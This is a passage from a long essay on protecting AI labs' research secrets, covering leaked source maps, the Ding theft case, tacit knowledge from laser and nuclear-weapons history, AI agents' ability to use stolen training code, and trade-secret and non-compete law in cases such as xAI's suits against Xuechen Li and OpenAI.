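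AI labs can also leak code through the software they publish for customers to install. Suppose a lab releases a coding tool. Before release, the lab's build program converts the code into a compact form that people find hard to read. For the engineers' convenience, the program can also produce a "source map", a file that matches the compact code to the original and may contain the original in full. If someone forgets to remove a map that contains the original, every customer receives the readable source code. Even if the lab withdraws the package within an hour, strangers may already have copied it.

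Isolation alone doesn't prevent this accident, since the lab intends the package to leave, but the check at the boundary might. A reviewer who compares the package with a list of approved files should notice one that doesn't belong, particularly if it is larger than all the others combined. Compartments would limit the harm, because if the team that builds the tool has no access to the training code, its mistakes can't reveal how the lab trains its models. An offline archive wouldn't protect code that the lab had just released.

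Suppliers can lose a lab's secrets too. If an outside company hosts the lab's code or chat, a break-in at that company can expose them, however careful the lab's own staff are. On an isolated network, the lab would have to run those services itself, which removes that risk but gives the lab more to maintain.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Ding was an unusually visible thief. He advertised his experience with Google's platform on stage in Beijing, and his slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build one. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases are similar but not quite as blatant. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

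A more careful person in Ding's position might well have got away with it. Google had accepted a signed promise and closed its investigation. If he had not pitched his company in public, he would probably have finished his last day and caught his flight, and nobody would have had a reason to search the old logs.

Inept thieves are easier to catch, but Ding's clumsiness seems to have helped him in court. Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government, which may make it harder to convict him of spying.

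Outsiders can learn from a theft only if the company notices it and then either tells someone or fails to keep it quiet. OpenAI knew about its forum breach in 2023, but the public learned of it only in 2024, through the press. For a trial, prosecutors also need a suspect they can arrest, which makes trials of employees living in California more likely than trials of hackers working for a foreign state. They need evidence too, and taking files leaves more of it than remembering information does. A researcher who joins a rival and describes an old employer's methods from memory may leave none.

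Judging a defence only by known leaks can greatly distort estimates of how well it works. In a hypothetical set of 100 thefts, clumsy insiders commit 20 and careful professionals commit 80. Half of the clumsy thefts come to light, but only one in 40 of the careful ones does, so the public knows of 12 cases, 10 of them by clumsy insiders. If isolation would have stopped 90 percent of the clumsy thefts and 30 percent of the careful ones, it would have stopped 80 percent of the known cases but only 42 percent of all 100 thefts.

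These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. There may be very few careful thefts, perhaps because rivals can learn enough by hiring people and reading papers. We can't tell from the shortage of known cases, because we would expect it whether professional theft was rare or was common and successful.

### Cheaper fixes, and the cases side by side

Even if the cases happened as reported, a sceptic could say that they call for better ordinary security, not isolation. Google could have blocked personal cloud accounts on its work laptops, and OpenAI could have disabled the spare ports on its televisions, without slowing anyone's research much.

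But each of these fixes closes one route, often after a thief has used it. Google had a system for spotting suspicious uploads, but Ding got past it by copying and pasting. An isolated network closes every route that depends on an internet connection, including routes nobody has thought of.

The sceptic has the better case on bulk copying by an employee, because blocking a few destinations would give a lab much of the benefit of isolation with a small part of the burden. Isolation is the stronger defence against an outside intruder whose method is unknown, as in the forum breach, if the lab is willing to move its everyday conversations onto the isolated system.

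The verdicts in the table are judgements, and the last row is the imaginary accident.

| Case | What got out, and how | What is established | Offline archive | Isolated network | Compartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | About 14,000 pages on AI chips and data centres, through notes uploaded to a personal cloud account | Theft proved at trial, with appeals pending; espionage counts overturned | Little help: he kept his own notes | Would have stopped the uploads, but not memory or photographs | Already existed, and he was inside it; smaller ones might have saved some categories |
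| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Design details from staff discussions; method of entry unknown | Press reports only | Would have removed older threads | Would probably have stopped it, if the forum was inside | Would have limited one stolen account, but perhaps not a captured server |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Possibly speech in an executive meeting room; unclear whether it captured any | Eavesdropping charge, not yet proved | No help | No help, apart from the searches and device bans that go with it | Already excluded the suspect; the room needed better protection |
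| Samsung and ChatGPT | Source code, through an outside chatbot | Reported leak, with no thief involved | No help with code in current use | Would have stopped it | Would have limited which code an employee could send |
| Source map left in a release | Readable code for a customer tool, in a public package | Illustrative | No help | Only if the boundary check caught the file | Would have kept training code out of the package |

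## Does a thief need the tacit knowledge that code leaves out?

At Linwei Ding's trial, a defence expert doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents Ding had taken. Engineers know things about their systems that are not recorded in any file, so a thief who takes only files misses them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

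Tacit knowledge comes up in two arguments about protecting research, which people often confuse. One is that stolen code is worth less than it seems, because using it takes skills that nobody wrote down. The other is that isolation gives limited protection, because staff carry those skills out of the building. Both can be true of the same lab, although the first is reassuring and the second is worrying.

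Suppose a rival needs 12 months to reproduce a lab's new training method on its own. With the stolen code it needs 9, because its engineers must still work out why the code does what it does. With a former employee of the lab but no code it needs 8, and with both it needs 2. In this invented example, keeping the code offline does nothing about the 4 months that the rival saves by hiring. But it matters more once the rival has hired someone, because stealing the code would then save 6 months instead of 3.

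This works only if the employee can't rewrite the code from memory. If the rival that had the employee but not the code needed 3 months instead of 8, isolation would delay it by one month. Rewriting from memory is realistic for a trick like gradient clipping, but much less so for a whole training pipeline.

Tacit knowledge gives a lab some protection against thieves who have never trained a large model. It gives much less against a competitor with strong researchers, who already have most of the skill and lack only the files. To stop its own skills from spreading, a lab has to keep its staff or limit how much each of them knows, and an isolated network does neither.

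### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that he knew how to ride a bicycle but couldn't tell anyone how he kept his balance.

Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on many details without attending to them. A cyclist, for example, watches the road while responding to small movements of the handlebars. He thought that concentrating on one of these details destroys its meaning, and that we are often unsure of them or don't know them at all. If so, even a willing expert can't pass everything on by answering questions.

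Polanyi also had a political reason to like this idea. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis writes that Polanyi feared state control of science, and that no state could possess knowledge this personal. A security team might hope that a thief couldn't possess it either.

Later writers use "tacit knowledge" more broadly. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition that also covers knowledge people haven't put into words. The difference matters to a lab because an engineer could explain an undocumented setting in an afternoon, and a thief might then find the explanation. The same engineer may be unable to explain how they sense that a training run is about to go wrong.

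### Why nobody could build the laser from a paper

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied how a skill of this kind spreads. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. The next year, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

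Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or phoning one that had a working laser, or by taking on someone from it. Four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge that Collins traced involved a person moving for a long period. Even a visit often wasn't enough. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

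In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one of the causes. The wire connecting a large, heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, as anyone would, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of the wire mattered.

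Experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American one used aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked.

But the scientists deliberately kept some of the missing knowledge secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A thief with the laboratory's private notes could have found those secrets, but the notes would have helped less with details that the scientists themselves hadn't noticed.

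### Copying the bomb from stolen plans

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the same idea to the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted to build one again would have to repeat much of the original work, even if they had the documents.

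Part of their evidence came from interviews with American weapons designers, which MacKenzie describes in a later version of the study in *Knowing Machines*. The designers had programs of up to a million lines for simulating an explosion, but they still used judgement to decide which parts of the results to trust. They said a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried and failed to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer knew.

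The Soviet bomb is the closest historical parallel to stolen code. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The team's leader later said that they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The stolen papers made them confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once, so they hit fewer dead ends, but they saved little labour.

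Britain knew the design and had more than twenty people, including Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. They helped write a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years to build a bomb. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium, and the team filled gaps in the explosive charges with PVC tape. Hiring people with direct experience doesn't guarantee a quick copy, because twenty people from a staff of thousands know only the parts they worked on. Compartments at an AI lab might similarly limit what a rival learns by recruiting its staff.

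But these timings are weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, which needed a new industry, and Britain gave its project fewer resources. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Every later nuclear country also seems to have succeeded in its first test, which fits poorly with a theory that emphasises how hard the skill is to recreate. And the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests.

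Dennis concludes more modestly that lacking tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures, but probably doesn't stop it. In AI research, even a delay could be valuable, because stolen code goes out of date while a rival learns to use it.

### What the Nth Country Experiment showed

In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to get the bomb. It tested whether physicists who knew nothing about bomb design could produce a credible design from public sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, worked on it half-time. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

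They had to avoid all classified information. They could ask for computer calculations and technical help, but only in writing, because the organisers worried that a colleague's raised eyebrow might tell them they were on the right track. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, points out that this also kept them from explaining and defending their ideas to other experts. They worked without the apprenticeship that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought so important.

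They chose a plutonium implosion bomb over a simpler uranium design, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published the surviving documents. Nobody built the bomb, but the following April the laboratory judged the design on paper in a "hypothetical test".

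Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, took the experiment to show that three young physicists could design a working bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein disagreed. The official report is too heavily redacted to show its verdict, and Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found only hints, most of them unfavourable. Two Livermore physicists reviewed the design with better computer programs, which gave different results from the team's. Confidence in the expected size of the explosion seemed unwarranted to them. The main evidence for success was Dobson's memory, decades later, of a senior colleague saying that the bomb would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

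Documents released since then make it seem more likely that the experiment succeeded. The laboratory described it as a success in later briefings, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". Both are still opinions about a design on paper. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory had picked people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

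The experiment is good evidence that capable people can replace a lot of inherited skill with published science and time. It did not test casting plutonium or shaping explosives, which gave the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. It is therefore stronger evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's claims about design than against their claims about manufacture.

### Code runs as written, until something breaks

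In AI research, the design is much closer to the finished tool than it was for Collins's laser. A training program is a complete set of instructions, and a stolen copy is exact. It includes even the details whose importance its programmers never noticed, comparable to the length of the wire in the laser.

This removes much of the difficulty that the laser builders faced, but only for what the file contains. A lab's training program usually depends on other internal programs, a particular arrangement of chips, and data in a particular format. A thief with different equipment has to change the program and needs to know which changes are safe.

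Large training runs also run into problems that the code doesn't resolve. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers had kept while training the language model OPT-175B on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. At times the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, shot up when it should have been falling. The engineers would then resume training from an earlier saved copy of the model and reduce the size of each correction, using their judgement to decide how far to go back and how much to reduce it.

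Google's engineers had similar trouble that year with a larger model, PaLM. Its loss jumped at about 20 irregularly spaced points in training. Each time, they restarted from shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the model was trained on them from a different starting point, so bad data alone couldn't explain the problem. Like the laser builders, the team had a fix that worked but couldn't fully explain why.

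Once a team publishes such a fix, though, anyone can use it, and engineers can build it into software. Dennis describes this happening with PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. AI training is changing in a similar way. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but only three incidents needed significant work by hand. The two Meta reports don't count exactly the same thing, but the need for manual work has clearly fallen. A thief who takes the recovery software also gets the skill that engineers built into it.

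Scaling up is harder to automate. Engineers often have to decide whether an idea that worked on a small model is worth an expensive test on a large one. The code shows which ideas the lab kept, but not how the lab would choose the next one.

### What happens when people and agents try to reproduce AI papers

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, tried to reproduce the main results of 255 AI papers without looking at their authors' code. In a 2019 paper, Raff reported succeeding with 63.5 percent of them. When Raff wrote to authors with questions, the success rate was about 85 percent if they replied and 4 percent if they didn't.

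That gap resembles Collins's result, but it may overstate how much talking to authors helps. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. And because Raff avoided the original code, an answer could be as simple as a missing setting, which a thief with the code would already have.

OpenAI gave AI agents a similar task in a 2025 test called PaperBench. The agents had to reproduce 20 recent papers, again without the authors' code, and the best agent earned 21 percent of the marks. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs reached 41 percent after 48 hours, against 27 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The o1 agent led at first, but the people overtook it after about a day. It could write code quickly but was worse at working out what to do when the results were wrong.

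The models in that test date from 2024, and agents have become far more capable since. A thief would also start with working code. The scores therefore underestimate what an agent could now do with stolen material.

### Can AI agents now supply the missing skill?

The hacking study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues showed that they can for some skills. But a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, while a team doing a large training run may wait weeks to find out.

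*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) tested the kind of judgement that such a team needs. The researchers showed language models the first 20 percent of each of 682 public training runs, along with a description of the experiment, and asked how the run would continue. The strongest models did as well as the best mathematical curve-fitting method on smooth loss curves, and better on the noisier scores from reinforcement learning.

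The models could also use knowledge about the experiment itself. In one set of runs that the researchers trained, the strongest models learned what had changed from run to run and could rank the runs before their early curves had separated. Experienced researchers do something similar when they decide which experiments to stop. A small open model trained on public runs matched the best language model on loss curves, so a thief might not need access to an American company's product.

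However, all the methods lost most of their skill when the logs were sparse, and none of the monitors the researchers tested could reliably predict when a run would fail. Experienced engineers may not foresee such failures either, as the trouble with PaLM suggests.

The table gives a rough judgement for each skill, based on these studies and on how training works. None of the studies tested an agent that had a lab's stolen code and a large cluster to run it on.

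| Skill | Where a thief might find it in files | How much of it an AI agent could supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the code to different machines | Code, settings, old error messages | Probably most of it |
| Recovering from hardware failures | Recovery software | Most of it, if the thief has that software |
| Judging from early results how a run will go | Records of similar runs | A good part, if the logs are detailed |
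| Spotting a failing run in advance | Perhaps nowhere | Not reliably |
| Choosing what to test at large scale | Plans and records of failed ideas | Some of it, though the evidence is thin |

AI agents probably most help thieves who have plenty of chips but few people who have trained a large model. A company or government in that position could once have stolen a training program and been unable to make it work, but it can now get much of the engineering help from an agent. Agents are less useful to a criminal group, which still lacks the chips, or to a leading competitor, which already has the people.

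A stolen recipe lets a thief skip the experiments, and the computing power for them, that even a very clever agent would need to invent an equivalent. The theft may eventually become less valuable if agents good enough to run the recipe also become good enough to invent their own.

### How a lab's records can give its skill away

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the models improved most when the researchers added records of related runs to the prompt, which cut the error on loss curves by 39 percent. Extra tools helped little. This may be the paper's most useful result for a security team, because a thief who takes a lab's experiment records could use them in the same way, and would get some of the judgement that the lab's staff built up by watching those runs.

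*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers similar evidence. In this study, language models learned from experts' decisions, described the knowledge behind them in words and helped pass it on to novices. The study is about how organisations manage knowledge, so its findings may not carry over fully to AI training. But it suggests a way around Polanyi's problem. A model could learn from a detailed enough record of an expert's decisions, without the expert having to explain anything.

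AI labs keep many such records. A chat channel may show which runs the senior engineers stopped, and the change history shows what they altered next. A thief who has both the code and those records gets far more than one who has only the code. A lab could keep the two in separate compartments, but its own researchers and agents also learn from the records.

As labs hand research to agents, more of the know-how will probably end up in files. An agent that rescues a failing run can leave a full transcript of what it tried and the reasons it gave, while an engineer may leave only one line in a log. Isolating the files would then protect more of the know-how, because a departing employee can't remember thousands of transcripts, but a thief who broke in would also get more.

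Some skill will stay in people's heads, but a lab can at least identify the people who have it. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, and argued that the lab could vet and closely monitor them. But he warned that a Chinese lab could offer any one of them $100 million to change jobs.

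## What do departing employees take with them?

Researchers also change labs for far less than $100 million, usually without breaking the law. Their former lab then depends on contracts, courts and their goodwill to keep what they remember secret.

### Skill that belongs to the researcher

American law lets employees keep their general skill and experience. Someone who has spent three years training large models can use that experience at a rival, for example to judge from an early loss curve whether a run is worth continuing. The former employer's unpublished code, settings and results remain its trade secrets.

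A secret still belongs to the employer after an employee memorises it. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that an insurance agency's confidential client information was still a trade secret even though a former employee had taken it only in memory.

The legal status of knowledge about what failed is less clear. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' laws, extends protection to long and expensive research proving that a process won't work. A lab could claim its records of failed training runs as trade secrets. But nobody can expect a researcher who watched an approach fail at one lab to recommend it at the next. During Waymo's suit against Uber over self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to get a frontal lobotomy before changing jobs. A researcher can probably express doubt about an idea without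 legal trouble, but handing over the results behind that doubt is much riskier.

### Why a one-sentence method is hard to protect

Suppose gradient clipping, which caps the size of each correction to a model during training, were still one lab's secret. An engineer leaves that lab for a rival whose training runs keep failing, and she suggests adding a cap. Her old employer would call that theft. She could reply that any competent engineer who saw the corrections grow too large might try a cap, and that the law allows a rival to discover the same method independently. She may not know whether she remembered the idea or worked it out.

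A departing employee can help her new colleagues without describing a secret method. If they list three possible fixes for a problem and she says she would start with the second, she has saved them two experiments.

Proving any of this in court would be hard. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, contrasts AI with an earlier case about self-driving cars, in which a company called WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a new firm, AllRide. AllRide showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place that WeRide's code required. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

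If a company builds a training pipeline unusually fast, that might suggest it stole one, because pipelines take a long time to build. Theft of gradient clipping can't be detected this way, since a good engineer could invent it in an afternoon. AI companies also release better models so often that a sudden improvement doesn't look suspicious.

### Confidentiality agreements and exit checks

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contractually requires employees to keep its confidential information secret during and after their employment, according to its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer. When they leave, they must return all of it, delete any copies on their own devices and let the company check. They may also have to sign a certificate confirming they have done so.

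The agreement defines confidential information to include "know-how" and any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which might cover most of what a good researcher has learned there. Courts don't always accept clauses like this. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms against a former employee because they were so broad that they would have kept him out of his profession.

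An exit certificate also depends on the honesty of the person who signs it. It mainly reminds careful people to check the old laptop at home and gives the company a simple breach-of-contract claim against anyone who lied.

Watching staff before they leave may help more. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise companies to monitor valuable employees more closely when they sell shares, interview elsewhere or hint at resigning. They also advise companies that hire from a rival to have each recruit certify that they aren't bringing the rival's secrets. This protects the new employer too, since a stolen file on its network could lead to a lawsuit against it.

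Exit checks are more complicated when employees work on their own devices. In a countersuit described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026), OpenAI accuses Apple of encouraging employees to do this, then keeping access to former employees' devices and accounts to catch those who join competitors. Apple calls the countersuit an attempt to distract from its own case.

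### Non-competes in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. The former employer doesn't have to prove what the person disclosed, because the person can't take the job.

California, where many of the leading American labs are based, refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses. The rule dates from 1872, and its main exceptions concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. The state's courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which some other states accept. It lets a company object to a former employee's new job because the job is so similar to the old one that the person is bound to use the company's secrets. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that California's courts see this as, in effect, a non-compete. Federal trade secret law also bars judges from putting conditions on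 someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. In April 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff there and paying them during that time. Six months was reportedly common for engineers working on its Gemini models, and a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used the clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people at DeepMind were contacting him every week in despair about how to escape their non-competes.

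British companies can also use "garden leave", in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll through a long notice period but does no work. They can't start elsewhere during that time because they are still employed. A researcher in San Francisco with the same knowledge could join a competitor within days of resigning.

Paid leave is useful because methods go out of date. The table shows how much a researcher who knew all of a lab's methods on the day they left could multiply a new employer's effective compute on arrival. It uses the earlier formula for stolen code and assumes that methods double in efficiency every eight months. The figures are illustrative and far too high for most people, who know only part of a lab's work.

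| Paid leave | New employer 12 months behind | New employer 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| 3 months | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | No gain |
| 12 months | No gain | No gain |

A lab that employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and loses 15 percent of them annually, would spend $75 million a year on six months' paid leave for everyone who left. Offering leave only to people in the most sensitive compartments would be much cheaper. Leave is less effective at keeping general skill from competitors, since people still know how to rescue a failing training run after a year away.

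### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, after renaming and compressing them. That day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI, and signed an exit certificate on 1 August.

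xAI sued him on 28 August. It says he admitted taking the material, both in a handwritten document and in meetings where his lawyer was present. It also claims that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. That is a litigant's estimate, and "years" seems doubtful when methods age so quickly.

On 2 September a judge temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its information had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to Li's filings, which Beck Reed Riden summarises. Officials told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Li has denied wrongdoing, and xAI's civil case against him was still open in June 2026.

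### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring at least eight xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. xAI alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code, and that the departing staff had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted anything he had downloaded before he joined.

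Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, and Lin found that they wouldn't. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees.

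xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets, or had encouraged staff to steal them. Hiring people who had allegedly taken files wasn't enough. Tishler suggests what might have been: a recruiter telling candidates to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on it, or signs of xAI's methods in OpenAI's products. At one point Lin said that xAI's argument about one worker was "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

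xAI's early success against Li hurt its case against OpenAI. Because the court had kept him from starting work, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that OpenAI had used what he took as an employee.

Lin let xAI file a new complaint but refused it a six-month pause to investigate. The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how Grok 4 worked. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She said employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a ruling for xAI could expose them to liability each time (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The latest reported step is xAI's July appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

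The rulings mean that xAI couldn't describe a transfer of secrets to OpenAI in enough detail to get access to OpenAI's internal records, where any proof would probably be. They don't establish that no secrets reached OpenAI. This requirement for detail is a serious obstacle for any lab that suspects a rival of using its methods, but it also protects researchers, who might find it hard to get hired if every interview could lead to a lawsuit.

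Apple has had more success against OpenAI. In July 2026 it sued the company and two former Apple employees over secrets about consumer devices, and it later accused at least 11 more people of keeping or using its information. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have experts copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). OpenAI denies Apple's allegations and has countersued, accusing Apple of learning about its plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies this. Although the dispute is about hardware, it shows that a lawsuit can restrict a rival before trial.

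### How often people move

The best public figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. In May 2025 it reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its recruits after two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI.

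If people leave at a steady rate, those figures mean about 11 percent of staff leave Anthropic each year and 18 percent leave OpenAI. A compartment of 50 people would lose five to nine members a year. Some of them go to universities or start companies, and new recruits may be more likely to leave than senior staff. Even so, the number of people outside the lab who know a secret could soon match the number inside.

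Meta then went on a hiring spree. A June 2025 memo from Mark Zuckerberg listed 11 recruits to its new "superintelligence" group, most of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The public evidence for 2026 is mostly individual moves, such as the return to OpenAI in January of Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple, but that figure comes from one side in a lawsuit and is weak evidence of movement between AI labs.

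### China's limits on travel

China has tried to restrict its researchers' movements more directly. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans first and describe their meetings afterwards. The *Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's parent firm. In March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, China stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

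Limits on Chinese AI researchers' foreign travel make it harder for foreign companies to recruit them or for foreign spies to meet them. The limits don't stop researchers from moving between Chinese labs, and may persuade ambitious ones to leave before the rules apply to them. An American lab could ask staff to report foreign trips, but it couldn't lawfully take their passports to keep them in the country.

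### Would lab staff keep secrets as soldiers do?

Yonatan Cale wants labs to do their engineering on isolated networks. In response to the objection that staff will take secrets to their next job, Cale argues that people on the Israeli military's isolated network kept its secrets because they understood why secrecy was important, and that lab employees could come to understand this too. Cale claims only that this works well enough for countries that take security seriously, not that it works perfectly.

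The argument is strongest for careless talk, which worried RAND's experts more than most other ways secrets could leak. A researcher who believes that a detail could help a hostile state is less likely to mention it at a party, and explaining the risk to staff takes almost no time or money.

A soldier who reveals classified information can go to prison even if nobody profits from it. Stealing a trade secret can also be a crime, but a researcher who gives a new employer a few useful hints faces a civil suit at most, and xAI's experience suggests that the old employer would struggle to win it. Armies also vet people before showing them secrets. Labs run background checks, but they recruit quickly and from all over the world.

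The biggest difference between soldiers and AI researchers is where they work next. Most soldiers go to employers who have no use for what they know about military operations, while an AI researcher's next employer may be working on the same problem and paying millions for help with it. Veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, are a closer comparison because many have founded cybersecurity companies. As far as outsiders can tell, they mostly keep quiet about particular operations but make good use of the skills they learned. That supports Cale on specific secrets, but it also shows how much skill people can legally take with them when they leave a secretive organisation.

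People also have to agree about who should have the secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union partly because they understood how important the bomb was. Lab employees are often as loyal to a cause or a research field as to a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction. I expect norms like Cale's to work fairly well against foreign governments and much less well between American labs, where moving to a competitor carries little shame.

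### What California gains from letting people leave

AnnaLee Saxenian argued in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston partly because its engineers moved and talked freely. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Clusters elsewhere in California had similarly high rates, which suggests that the state's law on non-competes played a part. But Californians in other industries moved no more than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

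A legal change in Michigan came closer to an experiment. In 1985 the state began allowing non-competes, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers then fell by about 8 percent relative to inventors in other states that didn't enforce the clauses.

Freer movement of employees can reduce investment. The economist Jessica Jeffers found that when states enforced non-competes more strictly, established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, but fewer new firms started. An AI lab might likewise hesitate to spend a billion dollars on experiments if competitors could hire the people who know the results. On the other hand, the eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 all eventually left Google, most of them to start companies, and Anthropic would not exist if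 OpenAI could have enforced a long non-compete against the employees who founded it.

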